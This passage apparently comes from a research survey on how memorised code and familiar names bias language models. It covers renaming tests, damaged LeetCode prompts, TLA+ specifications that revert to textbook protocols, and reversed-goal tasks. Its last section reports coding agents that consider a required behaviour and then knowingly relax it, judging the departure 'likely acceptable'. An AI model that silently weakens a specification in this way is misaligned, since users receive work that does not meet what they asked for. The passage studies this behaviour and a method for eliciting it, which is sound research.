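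*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared how well small models and 50 computer science students predicted the outputs of 20 short functions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 63.8% with the original names, 64.2% with meaningless names and 51.8% with misleading ones. The students' average changed little, from 40.5% to 38.7% and 38.0%. The most experienced students did best with misleading names, at 55.6%, perhaps because they stopped trusting the names and read the code, but they were only a subgroup of the 50.

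Stronger models can cope with disguised code when given all of it. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to translate short programs from four other languages into Python. They disguised the programs in five ways, including replacing names with neutral or random ones. With the code disguised, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 92.9% to 90.0%, while Qwen3-Coder-30B's rose from 88.3% to 90.5%. In ObfusEval, by contrast, a model had to write the function from a description, so it had to supply much more from memory.

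Even GPT-4.1 sometimes made mistakes when familiar variable names were replaced. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the search range, and programmers usually call the ends and centre of that range `low`, `high` and `mid`. When Wen and colleagues changed these names to `a`, `b` and `c`, GPT-4.1 wrote the wrong condition for ending the loop. It wrote the program correctly when they restored the original names.

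### Problems recognised from damaged text

Cues other than identifiers can also lead a model to reproduce a familiar program. In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues at the University of Cambridge (2025) damaged the text of programming problems until people could no longer understand it. They tested five models, including DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, on 20 old problems from the practice site LeetCode and 20 that the site published in March 2025, after the models' release.

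The researchers added typos, deleted words or cut off the end of the text, each at ten levels of severity up to 1.0. Four researchers with strong coding skills reviewed samples and judged the problems impossible to solve above level 0.5. Above level 0.7, the models solved old problems in 122 of 900 attempts and new problems in none.

One damaged problem consisted only of the words "Given a signed 32-bit integ". All five models wrote a program that reverses the digits of an integer, which is what the original problem asks for. That task can't be deduced from the fragment, so the models must have recognised the opening.

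The new problems were also harder for the models even without damage, which accounts for some of the gap. GPT-4o mini solved 66% of the undamaged old problems and 45% of the undamaged new ones. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why performance fell so much faster on the new problems as damage increased. At damage level 0.3, performance was 5% lower on the old problems and 49% lower on the new ones, relative to the undamaged text.

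Recognizing a familiar problem misled the models when the task only resembled it. A well-known LeetCode problem asks for the median of two sorted lists combined. The researchers kept much of its wording but asked for the median of each list separately and removed the statement that the lists were sorted. All five models wrote a program for the original problem instead.

In another variation, the task was to decide which of two joined lists was longer. All five models solved it when the text was intact, but none did when the text was damaged. Three then relied on the task's resemblance to the median problem and wrote the median program, while the other two wrote something unrelated.

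Renaming identifiers is of limited use to specification writers because the rest of the prompt can still reveal the original task. The altered median task kept the list sizes *m* and *n* and the same style of constraints as the original. Someone who only replaced `median` with `method1` in such a prompt would leave the model plenty to recognise.

### Wrong names in reconstructed code

So far, familiar names have mostly led models towards what they remember. Names in the prompt can also override what a model correctly knows. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) studied this in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, using Claude Opus 4.6 and two JavaScript programs, one that simulates forces between the points of a diagram and one that finds a path across a grid.

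Guzmán Lorenzo first gave parts of the programs wrong names. In the simulation, the strength of a force that pushes points apart was renamed `attraction`, and a value that slows movement was renamed `amplification`. A tool then obfuscated the code, scrambling its structure and storing the names in an encoded table. Claude had to turn it back into readable code.

Claude kept wrong names in all 13 runs with the basic request, eight on the simulation and five on the path finder. Yet its comments often showed that it understood the code. For example, it would write `attraction` and describe the value beside it as the strength of repulsion. Of the 17 simulation runs that kept a wrong name in the code, 15 had a comment or explanation that described the operation correctly.

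Asking Claude to check the names made no difference. Guzmán Lorenzo tried three prompts that asked for checking, one of which warned that the names might be deliberately wrong, and ran each three times. Both wrong names survived in all nine runs. Asking for a fresh implementation worked much better:

| Request (five runs each) | Kept `attraction` | Kept `amplification` |
|---|---|---|
| Deobfuscate the code | 5 | 5 |
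| Rewrite it with correct names | 4 | 3 |
| Write a fresh implementation | 1 | 0 |

On the path finder, a fresh implementation removed the wrong names in all five runs. Guzmán Lorenzo also confirmed that the new programs kept the main structure of the originals.

Claude may have treated the first request like a translation, with the names in the table as part of the source text. That would be defensible, since the wrong names were in the program and someone who asks for deobfuscated code may want exactly those names back. Claude kept even `combustion`, which has nothing to do with repulsion, in all five runs of one test. But when every name came from engineering, Claude replaced them all with correct terms, perhaps because it recognised that the vocabulary belonged to another subject.

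Results on readable code were mixed. In a few exploratory tests, Claude corrected the wrong names. In a later pilot, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 had to check each name in readable code that had wrong names and correct comments. Both models noticed problems in some runs, but neither fully corrected the names in any of the six runs.

The study comprises 192 runs, 183 with Claude Opus 4.6 and nine with Haiku 4.5. They cover only two programs and are spread across 50 conditions, with three to six runs each. One person designed the tests, ran them and judged the comments knowing which names were wrong. The difference between the requests is large enough to take seriously, but it may not hold for other models or programs.

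Always asking for a fresh implementation could also be risky. That request helped because Claude's memory supplied the right names for standard algorithms. If the code deliberately departs from the standard algorithm, the same request might restore the standard behaviour along with the standard names.

### Recognising algorithms without their names

Names both helped and hurt models in a study of algorithm recognition. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*, Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026) gave models functions from real Java projects and asked whether each implemented a particular algorithm, such as binary search or bubble sort. They then repeated the test with random names.

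They measured recall, the share of real implementations that a model found, and precision, the share of its positive answers that were right.

| Model | Recall: original / random names | Precision: original / random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 92% / 88% | 60% / 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80% / 84% | 67% / 79% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 90% / 85% | 59% / 76% |

GPT-4o mini and Mixtral missed more of the real implementations when the original names were replaced. Neumüller and colleagues write that recall fell for all three models, but their figures show a rise for Llama. Precision improved for every model. They suggest this is probably because a function called `sort` may not be bubble sort, and a model without the name has to rely on what the code does. The true precision may be somewhat higher throughout, because the researchers counted any implementation missing from the benchmark's labels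 as a false alarm.

A name therefore helps a model understand code and also leads it to recall other code with that name. The two effects are hard to separate because both depend on what the model learned about the name in training. If a function is called `median`, the model can infer that it takes numbers and returns a middle value. But the model also becomes more likely to average the two middle values of an even-length list, even if the specification asks for the lower one. Calling the function `method1` weakens that association, but then the specification has to supply all the information the model would have got from the name.

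## Does a lower score after renaming show that the model was remembering?

Researchers often use renaming to test for memory. They give a model the same task with its original identifiers and with new ones, and if the score falls with the new ones, they conclude that the model was recalling the original. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) applies this reasoning to reworded test questions. A model that can answer the question without having memorised it should do equally well on both wordings, so one that memorised the published version should do better on the original. Le and colleagues interpreted the lower scores on their renamed programs in much the same way.

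We can infer remembering from a lower score only if the renamed task is exactly as hard as the original for a model that has seen neither. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, October 2026) tested that assumption and found that scores can fall for other reasons.

### A barrier with the wrong names

Their tasks use TLA+, a language in which engineers describe how a system may behave, so that they can find design errors before they build it. A simple clock might look like this:

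```text
VARIABLE hr
Init   == hr \in 1..12
Next   == hr' = IF hr = 12 THEN 1 ELSE hr + 1
TypeOK == hr \in 1..12
```

The clock starts at any hour from 1 to 12, and each step moves it to the next hour (`hr'` is the value of `hr` after the step). `TypeOK` is a property that should hold in every state. The model checker TLC explores every state that a finite version of the system can reach and checks such properties. A configuration file lists them by name, for example `INVARIANT TypeOK`. If the author had called the property `ValidHour`, the check would fail with this file even though the clock was right.

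The tasks came from a collection that Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues built from public repositories for *TLA+-Bench* (2026). Each task has an English description, a configuration file and a human-written reference specification. The model sees only the description. *ALIAS* replaced the names in each reference specification with random strings of the same length and made matching changes to the description and configuration file. It kept the 111 tasks whose renamed specifications still passed TLC.

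One task describes a barrier, where processes wait for each other. Each process starts in state "b0" and may move to "b1", and once all of them are in "b1", they return to "b0" together. The task also requires a type correctness condition and a temporal barrier property, but the description doesn't name them. The configuration file requires the names `TypeOK` and `BarrierProperty`, which a model might guess. After renaming, it requires `Octvcq` and `Bvwcdylhaazalut`, which are also missing from the description, so a model fails even if it writes the barrier perfectly.

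In 78 of the 111 tasks, the configuration file required at least one name that the description left out. The researchers therefore graded the answers in two ways, by name and by behaviour. The behaviour grader matches the variables in the model's answer to those in the reference, whatever their names, and checks whether the two systems allow the same steps. It accepted all 90 renamed references it could handle and rejected all 105 deliberately altered ones.

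| Model and grade | Original names | New names | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, by name (111 tasks) | 28.3% | 18.2% | 10.1 points |
| GPT-5, by name (111 tasks) | 9.2% | 7.0% | 2.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8, by behaviour (90 tasks) | 38.4% | 35.3% | 3.1 points |
| GPT-5, by behaviour (90 tasks) | 10.9% | 10.9% | 0.0 points |

On the same 90 tasks, scores graded by name fell by 10.4 and 2.4 points, so the smaller set of tasks doesn't explain the difference. In the barrier task, all five of Opus's answers with new names failed when graded by name but passed when graded by behaviour. Across the 78 tasks with an unstated name, Opus's name-based score fell from 11.3% to zero.

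Some of the drop in score that disappeared when grading ignored names may still have involved memory. A model that had memorised the published barrier would know to call its property `BarrierProperty`, and could pass the original task for that reason. Grading that ignores names can't detect this kind of recall. Bisharat and colleagues note that 77 of the 333 unstated names follow conventions such as `TypeOK`, which a model can guess without having seen the file. For the other names, the scores don't show whether a model that got them right had guessed or remembered.

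A more direct test for memory was to give Opus the opening of each published file and ask it to continue. In 46 cases the continuation shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the real file. If renaming measured memory, those tasks should have lost the most, but they lost 8.7 points under the name-based grade, compared with 11.1 for the rest. The continuation test is unreliable, though, because TLA+ files share a lot of standard text. Opus also produced matches of that length for 25 of the renamed files, which exist nowhere online.

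### Three causes of a fall

A lower score after renaming may mean that the model had memorised the program and lost a cue that helped it recall it. But the score can also fall because the grader looks for names that weren't in the prompt, or because the new names are hard to work with, like the confusing strings `lI1l` and `l11I` in the experiments by Le and colleagues. Random names also take up more tokens, and the references in *ALIAS* grew from 1,457 tokens to 1,630 on average.

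Grading by behaviour corrects for the missing names, but Opus still lost 3 points, which could be due to memory, the strange names or chance. The 95% confidence interval, the range of falls reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.9 to 7.3 points, which includes zero.

### Training two copies on different halves

To separate the effect of memory from the effect of unfamiliar names, Bisharat and colleagues needed to know which tasks a model had seen. They split the 111 test tasks randomly in half and fine-tuned (trained further) one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on each half, so each task was used to fine-tune only one copy. Both copies also trained on 292 other TLA+ tasks. The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma 4 31B.

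Let *c<sub>s</sub>* be the share of correct answers to task *s* with the original names, and *r<sub>s</sub>* the share with new names. The difference in differences, averaged over *n* tasks, is

DiD = (1/n) Σ<sub>s</sub> [(c<sub>s</sub> − r<sub>s</sub>)<sub>seen</sub> − (c<sub>s</sub> − r<sub>s</sub>)<sub>unseen</sub>]

The fall on unseen tasks estimates the cost of strange names. The DiD is the additional fall on tasks that the model had practised, which estimates the part due to memory. These are Gemma's results, graded by behaviour:

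| Gemma 4 31B | Original names | New names | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task seen in fine-tuning | 22.0% | 17.1% | 4.9 points |
| Task not seen | 14.0% | 12.7% | 1.3 points |

The difference-in-differences (DiD), which is the fall on practised tasks minus the fall on unseen ones, is 4.9 − 1.3 = 3.6 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 8.2. For Qwen, the fall on unseen tasks was 4.9 points (2.0 to 8.4) and the DiD was 3.3 (−0.2 to 7.3). Qwen therefore lost about 8 points on tasks it had practised, and more than half as many on tasks it hadn't. In a conventional renaming test, the whole 8-point loss would have been attributed to memory.

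Under the name-based grade, the DiD was 3.5 points for Qwen and 5.8 for Gemma, and both intervals lay above zero. This fits the suspicion about `BarrierProperty`, because a model that learns the unstated names in training can use them on the original task but not on the renamed one.

Memory showed up much more clearly in the probabilities the models gave to the reference text. Training on a task raised Qwen's average log-probability per token by 0.34 with the original names and by 0.18 with new ones. The gain was larger with the original names on all 110 tasks measured. It was still 0.07 larger on keywords and other text that renaming left unchanged, so the original names also helped the model predict the code around them.

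An effect can be strong on probabilities and weak on correctness, because a model can memorise an item without exploiting it. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes earlier work by Magar and Schwartz that separates memorisation, where a model has stored an item, from exploitation, where the stored item changes its answer.

Bisharat and colleagues go too far in writing that memory plays no part in the 4.9-point fall on unseen tasks. The tasks came from public repositories, and Qwen and Gemma may have seen them in their original training, so some of the fall could reflect memories from then. The estimate also varied between analyses. In another pair of models, which had trained on the raw files without descriptions, the fall on unseen tasks was only 0.4 points (−3.6 to 4.4). In the main Qwen experiment, it was 9.8 points on the 43 tasks where no answer had hit the length limit. The researchers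 trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

### Other measures of memory

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tried to measure memory in eight open code models on 19 collections of tasks. They define the memorisation advantage of a model M as

ma(M, x, y) = |p(y | x) − p(y | x′)|

Here *x* is an input from the training data, *y* is the output that goes with it, and *x′* is a similar input that the model hasn't seen. The advantage is the change in the probability of *y*.

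One study didn't have full knowledge of the training data, so it estimated how much a model relied on memory by altering each input in small steps and recording the largest drop in performance between one step and the next. It paraphrased English prompts and gave random names to more and more of the variables in code. A sudden drop suggests memory, and a gradual decline suggests understanding.

The clearest result is for StarCoder, which scored about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems that was included in its training data. Most other models scored below 0.4 on code generation. The results for program repair are harder to interpret. Defects4J, an old collection of Java bugs that many researchers suspect is in the training data, scored only 0.2 to 0.4, while ConDefects, which was designed to reduce such overlap, had a median of about 0.7. If the score measures memory, Defects4J should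 have scored higher than ConDefects.

Djiré and colleagues suggest that models have learned general lessons from the kinds of bugs in Defects4J. But they acknowledge that a high score can reflect a gap in knowledge instead of memory. The simple renaming test has the same weakness. They also say that a model may have seen a text so often that small changes no longer disturb its recall. The score would then be low, so the measure can miss the strongest memories.

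*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports results that make memory look more likely on Defects4J. The paper replaces identifiers with synonyms and rewrites code in equivalent forms, for example by turning `for` loops into `while` loops. All seven models repaired fewer Defects4J bugs after these changes, with drops ranging from 4 points for GPT-4o to 16 for Llama 3.1 8B. On GitBug-Java, a set of bugs from 2023, neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse.

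This comparison of old and new bugs resembles the one between seen and unseen tasks, but the new set is small, with only 17 bugs that GPT-4o could repair. The analysis also included only bugs that a model had repaired at least once in their original form. This rule let in bugs that the model had repaired once by luck and left out bugs that it repaired only after the changes, so some drop in the score was likely even without memory. But the same rule applied to GitBug-Java, so it does not explain well why the two sets differed.

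After renaming, the four open models' scores on Defects4J dropped most on code whose original version the model had found most predictable, which is a sign of familiarity. For three of the models, the drops grew again on the least predictable code, where memory is an unlikely cause.

Another approach leaves the prompt alone and compares two versions of a model. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) gave the beginnings of functions to versions from before and after training on those functions. For 0.3% to 3.4% of functions, only the later version reproduced the function's behaviour in code that looked different from the original. Both versions get the same prompt, so strange names can't affect the comparison, but the method requires access to the training data and to an earlier version of the model. *Correcting test set contamination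 by spiking the training data* (2026) deliberately places test items in the training data. In its experiments, methods for detecting memorised items worked well on heavily repeated items but were close to guessing on those with little repetition.

### Crossing names with behaviour

These methods test whether a model has seen a particular task. Someone who writes an unusual specification needs to know how strongly a familiar name biases the model toward the usual behaviour, whether or not the model has seen that exact program. A test can measure this by varying the names and the behaviour separately.

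For the median, that takes four prompts. Two name the function `median` and two name it `method1`. For each name, one prompt specifies the average of the two middle values and the other specifies the lower one. Every prompt defines the function's behaviour in full, and the tests include inputs on which the two definitions give different results, such as [1, 3, 5, 9]. A real experiment would do the same with many functions. The pass rates below are invented to show the calculation.

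| Invented pass rates | Standard behaviour | Altered behaviour | Cost of the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar names | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Neutral names | 88% | 80% | 8 points |

The effect that goes with the names is

(95 − 60) − (88 − 80) = 35 − 8 = 27 points

A conventional renaming test uses only the standard behaviour, so it would show a 7-point fall, from 95% to 88%. On the altered task, the same renaming raises the score by 20 points. The 27 points are the sum of the 7 points that familiar names add when they fit the behaviour and the 20 points they take away when they don't. If neutral names make both tasks harder by the same amount, that effect cancels out. So does any extra difficulty of the altered behaviour, if it is the same under both kinds of name.

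Several experiments contain parts of this design. Thimmaiah and colleagues used swapped symbols, which correspond roughly to familiar names with altered behaviour, and new symbols, which correspond roughly to neutral names with standard behaviour. *AlgoBench* (2026) pairs known problems with versions whose new constraints rule out the old algorithm. Pass rates fell by 16% on average. The benchmark also counts how often a model uses the old algorithm anyway. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this rate rose from 3.6% to 30.0% when the prompt included the most similar original problem. The four-prompt test also needs this kind of count, because pass rates alone don't separate the remembered average from ordinary mistakes.

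Even then, the 27 points might not all come from memory overriding the specification. The model might treat the mismatch between `median` and its definition as the user's mistake and correct it. The output would be the same, but it would result from an inference about what the user wants. Repeating the test with a note that the unusual definition is deliberate would help tell these explanations apart.

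The altered behaviour may also be harder to implement under some names than others. Wu and colleagues discuss a similar problem in their test on famous melodies. A model asked for a note in an unusual key might first recall it in the usual key and then convert it, which adds a step. Similarly, a model asked to write `median` might recall the familiar function and then have to modify it, whereas it might write `method1` directly from the definition. *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (2025) changes one piece of logic in a known task and uses a language model to check that the new version is about as difficult. This check helps, but it can't show that the two versions are equally difficult for the model being tested.

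A model given neutral names can still draw on memory, because it can recognise a task from its description, as happened with the damaged LeetCode problems. The renamed descriptions in *ALIAS* still mention algorithms such as Paxos by name. *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) distinguishes reciting a stored text from retrieving an algorithm that the model knows well enough to express in a new form. Renaming may prevent recitation without preventing retrieval. Memory may therefore have caused some of the 8-point loss with neutral names, and a steady score after renaming doesn't show that a model worked without memory.

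Percentage points can also mislead near the top of the scale, where a score has little room to rise, so it helps to compare odds as well. With familiar names, the alteration cuts the odds of success from 19:1 to 1.5:1, a factor of nearly 13. With neutral names, it cuts them from about 7.3:1 to 4:1, a factor of less than 2. The effect appears on both scales in this example, but a smaller effect might appear on only one of them.

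The test also needs many tasks, because the result combines the random error of four scores. With 100 independent tasks in each of the four groups and one attempt at each task, the 95% interval around 27 points would extend about 15 points either way. Narrowing that to 5 points either way would take roughly 850 tasks per group, though usually fewer if all four groups used the same tasks.

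## Do models follow a design that departs from the textbook version?

The four-prompt test for `median` changes one detail of one function. A real system can depart from the familiar design in many places and still use the same name. For example, Raft is a published protocol that lets a group of servers agree on one ordered log of changes even if some of them fail. The data store etcd has its own version of Raft, which divides the protocol into steps in its own way.

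In an article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems research, the team behind the TLA+ tool Specula describes asking Claude for a formal description of etcd's version of Raft. The result had valid syntax and ran in the model checker TLC, but it resembled the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper and had very little to do with etcd.

In this task, the model writes a specification from code instead of the other way around, but the conflict is the same. The prompt contains one design, and the model has learned a better-known one. The output is a report about etcd, so any part that describes the textbook protocol instead is false.

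### Checking a description against a running system

Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, built a test that can tell the two designs apart. It covers eleven systems, from a simple lock of 213 lines to the 5,360 lines with which the coordination service ZooKeeper elects a leader. In the basic version, a model receives the source code and a list of the actions to describe. Its TLA+ then goes through four stages:

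1. Syntax: a parser checks whether the TLA+ is valid.
2. Runtime: TLC runs the description and records which actions work without an error.
3. Conformance: the researchers record the real system while it runs and check whether the description allows the same steps.
4. Invariants: TLC checks properties that should always hold, for example that only one thread has the lock at a time.

The third stage is the one that compares the description with this particular system. Its score is

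conformance = code actions reproduced without a mismatch / all code actions recorded in the system

The newer version of the test cuts each recording into short windows containing a state, an action and the next state. TLC checks whether the described action leads from the first state to the second, so a failure points to a specific step.

Claude Sonnet's description of ZooKeeper failed on the way servers store votes. Each server keeps only the latest vote from every other server, but Sonnet wrote a set that keeps them all. Suppose server B votes for A and then changes its vote to C:

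| Votes stored from B | ZooKeeper's code | Sonnet's description |
|---|---|---|
| After the first vote | A | A |
| After the change | C | A and C |

A later vote count can then differ from any count in the real system. According to SIGOPS, collecting all votes as evidence is a common pattern in textbooks on formal methods.

Sonnet's description also prevented servers from handling messages from later rounds, which ZooKeeper servers do in every election. When a ZooKeeper server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, it first moves to round 2 and then handles the message. Sonnet merged the two steps into a condition that the message's round must not be higher than the server's own. SIGOPS counts this as textbook modelling too, though a model could make the same mistake by compressing the code carelessly.

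Nearly all the models in the 2026 tests scored close to 100% on syntax, but the leading models averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. Invariant scores ranged from 16% for the weakest model to 81% for Gemini 3.1.

Agents that can explore a repository and use tools did much better. SIGOPS describes Claude Code and Codex as already strong at this work, and reports that Specula, an agent specialised in TLA+, got full conformance and invariant scores on all the current tasks. The 46% applies to language models without such tools, so it is a poor measure of what the best systems of 2026 can do. Full scores still cover only the behaviour in the recordings. In one run, the recordings didn't include one of the lock operations, so that operation could not be checked.

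### How much of the low scores is memory?

Cheng and colleagues write that models "sometimes" imitated classic TLA+ descriptions from their training data, but don't give a count. For etcd, they name three other difficulties: the amount of code, the complexity of the protocol, and the work of expressing structures such as logs in TLA+.

Their first results, from mid-2025 models, show how much those difficulties matter. Given etcd's code, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 failed at the syntax stage. Claude Sonnet 4 passed that stage and scored 7.69% on conformance and 69.23% on invariants. A description of textbook Raft could produce these scores, because it would satisfy Raft's general safety rules even where its steps differ from etcd's. But only 25% of the actions in Sonnet's description ran without error, so it may have broken few rules because little happened in it.

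In a second method, the model translated the code statement by statement before assembling the result. Sonnet's conformance doubled to 15.38%, still only the equivalent of two actions in 13. Translating this way keeps the model close to the code, which should reduce the influence of memory, but it also divides a long input into manageable pieces. Either effect could explain the gain.

In a review of the benchmark, the blogger at emptysqua.re says he thinks that reading thousands of lines of code confuses models so much that they get TLA+ syntax wrong, and that colleagues get better results from design documents written in English. This is anecdotal, but encouraging for people who generate code from such documents. The blogger also points out that the prompt included a lot about etcd's design. It listed the four states a server can be in and required a preliminary round of voting that etcd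 uses by default. Even with these features listed, the models didn't describe etcd faithfully.

Dubray (2026), in *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, found an error that looked like a clear case of models relying on memory. Four Claude models described the simplest system in the benchmark, a lock, as a JavaScript module, and Dubray replayed 28 recorded steps through each description. A program can either wait until the lock is free or try once and carry on if the lock is taken. The three stronger models described waiting correctly but failed all three cases in which a single try should have succeeded. Dubray notes that the waiting version is abundant in textbooks and training data, while the other is less common.

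Dubray then had each model write a single function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, instead of a module with several interacting parts. All four models now scored 100% on the lock, even without an added explanation of how it behaves. They could therefore describe the less common operation, and the module format must have contributed to the earlier errors. With the module format, Claude Fable 5, the most capable of the four, had failed all 11 steps that release the lock because its code relied on an extra variable that the replay did not set.

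The simpler format did not help with etcd. None of 20 single-attempt descriptions passed every stage, although a handwritten one matched all 97 recorded steps. Dubray concludes that the difficulty at this scale is understanding the protocol. Recall of the textbook version is well documented in individual cases, such as Claude's copy of the Raft appendix, but the average scores also reflect a good deal of ordinary difficulty with the task.

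### Class designs that models changed

In ordinary development, the model receives a design and writes code from it. *From What to How* (He, Chen and Cao, 2026) tested this with 30 small Java projects, such as systems for managing airlines, libraries and paper reviews. Each project had a description, three to six requirements and a class diagram showing the program's classes, their data and operations, and how they relate.

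The diagram for the paper-review system let one user hold several roles at once. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B replaced this structure with a simpler one. In outline, the two designs look like this:

```java
// specified
class User { List<UserRole> roles; }
class Author extends UserRole { }
class Reviewer extends UserRole { }

// generated
class Author extends User { }
class Reviewer extends User { }
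```

In the generated version, a user is either an author or a reviewer. No one would notice the difference until someone who had submitted a paper also had to review one, so a test needs to include such a person to distinguish the two designs. Programmers know the specified structure as the role object pattern, but direct subclasses are the more obvious way to represent kinds of user.

The full-size DeepSeek-R1 made smaller changes. It renamed `calculateTotalPrice()` as `calculateTotalArtworkPrice()`, and it gave another method a parameter of type `LocalDateTime` where the diagram specified `Date`, an older Java type. In a loan system, its method for setting an application's customer also added the application to that customer's list. The test added it too, so the total came to 11,000 instead of 5,500. He and colleagues call this a misreading of the diagram. The model may have been following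 the common Java practice of updating both sides of a link together.

The researchers varied how much of the design they gave the model. A code skeleton is the real Java files with the bodies of the main methods removed. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of five attempts passes all of a project's tests.

| Model | No design | Class diagram | Code skeleton | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
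| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 0% | 6% | 76% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0% | 2% | 58% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 6% | 42% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 5% | 47% | 47% |

The first column means little, because a model without the design has to guess the names that the tests use, as in the renamed TLA+ tasks. With the diagram, the names are in the prompt, so a wrong name is a departure from the design. But the score still overstates how far the code departs, because one missing method can fail a whole project. DeepSeek-R1's method names matched the reference in 88% of cases with the diagram and 99% with the skeleton.

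Some failures also suggest too little knowledge rather than too much. The tests required a method for reading each piece of data in the diagram, such as `getCourses()` for `courses`. The prompt specified these methods, and Java programmers write them routinely, yet one model left some out. Others did not import `Date`. He and colleagues think that models lack the unwritten conventions for turning a diagram into code, and a skeleton supplies most of them.

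The study therefore shows that models altered explicit designs, but not how often a remembered design was the reason. The role structure is the clearest example because the change is in the design itself, and correcting the names would not have fixed it. All seven models date from 2023 to January 2025, and the best recent ones would probably do better.

### Familiar problems with the goal reversed

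A sharper test keeps a well-known problem and reverses what it asks for. Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite 100 LeetCode problems in this way, among other changes, and gave the results to nine models. These are four of the cases they examined by hand:

| Task | Original goal | Reversed goal | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine 12 and 9 with a bitwise OR after doubling one of them | Largest value: 30 | Smallest value: 25 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 30 |
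| Split "leetscode" into dictionary words and count the leftover letters | Fewest: 1 | Most: 9 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 1 |
| Count passengers aged 75, 92 and 40 | Over 60: 2 | 60 or under: 1 | Qwen2.5-Coder: 2; Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek 14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash: 1 |
| Count pairs of numbers by whether two of their digits share a factor | No shared factor: 7 | Shared factor: 3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek 14B: 7; Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash: 3 |

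In the first task, doubling 12 gives 24, and the bitwise OR of 24 and 9 is 25. Doubling 9 instead gives 18, and the bitwise OR of 12 and 18 is 30. The prompt asked for the smallest value, but Gemini found 30. Finding the smallest value takes the same kind of search as finding the largest, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the error.

The pass rates from this experiment are misleading because many of the tests still expected the original answers, a mismatch Roh and colleagues acknowledge. Qwen2.5-Coder passed the passenger task because it ignored the prompt, while the three models that followed the prompt failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95% on the original problems and 42.6% on the fully reversed ones, but some of that 42.6% came from programs that solved the wrong problem.

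Some prompts were also odd. The reversed word-splitting task is pointless, since using no words leaves the most letters, and a careful reader might suspect a mistake. For a milder set of reversals, Llama had instructions to change the examples as little as possible, so a prompt could describe one task but give examples of another. A model that followed the examples would then seem to have ignored the description.

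Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, avoided that conflict by removing the examples. They took 50 LeetCode problems, had Claude Sonnet 4 flip a decisive word such as "max" to "min", and repeated this up to ten times per problem. The models tested included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the function kept its original name, 46% of the programs still passed the original tests, compared with 34% when it had the neutral name `solved`. Versions that reason at length before answering did no better.

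The 12-point difference fits the earlier evidence that familiar names lead models to write familiar programs. But it could also come from conflicting instructions in the prompt. If a function has "max" in its name while the altered text asks for a minimum, the model may follow the name because it is in the prompt, without relying on memory.

Failing the original tests doesn't show that a program solved the new problem either, because a broken program fails them too. The models failed to solve roughly 8% to 15% of the problems even in their original form, so the share that adapted correctly is probably lower than the 54% that failed the old tests. But some flips may not have changed the correct answers, in which case a program could pass the old tests and still be correct. In AlgoBench, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely reused the old algorithm unless the prompt included the original problem.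 AlgoBench changes problems in a different way, but the gap suggests that how often models revert depends heavily on how researchers alter the task.

### Requirements that an agent decides to relax

A program can depart from its specification even when the model noticed the requirement and worked out how to meet it. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes agents that consider a correct choice but settle for one that does not meet the requirement, for a reason they find acceptable. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's term for taking an option that is good enough.

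One example concerns cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into typed objects. The task was to handle input in which some fields convert and others fail. A `refine` method should accept new data, "fixing failed fields with new data while preserving structured fields". Suppose field `a` converted correctly and field `b` failed. If the new data contains values for both, `refine` should repair `b` and leave `a` unchanged.

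An agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash first considered exactly that. It rejected the idea because a failed field missing from the new data would lose its original error message, though the task didn't require keeping that message. Instead, it merged all the new data with the old input, so a new value for `a` could overwrite the good one. Its reasoning described this as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The program failed two of 69 tests.

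Wang and Zhang found four kinds of reason. An agent may reinterpret the requirement, as here, assume that some cases it covers will never arise, decide that a weaker version is good enough, or believe that the requirement conflicts with another one.

To reveal such decisions, the researchers interrupted the agent before it wrote any code and asked it to advise the project's maintainers on where its plans differed from the task description, then to recheck each of those choices. Across 113 tasks, the agent reported satisficing in 61 when running on GPT-5.6-Luna and in 105 when running on DeepSeek V4 Flash. These counts include choices on which the agent was still undecided, and a report doesn't prove that the finished code would have been wrong.

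The procedure raised GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate from 44.3% to 50.2%. Only asking the agent to look for mistakes in its plan left the rate at 44.2%, presumably because the agent did not regard these choices as mistakes. In the cattrs task, the agent reread the requirement, returned to its first idea and passed all 69 tests.

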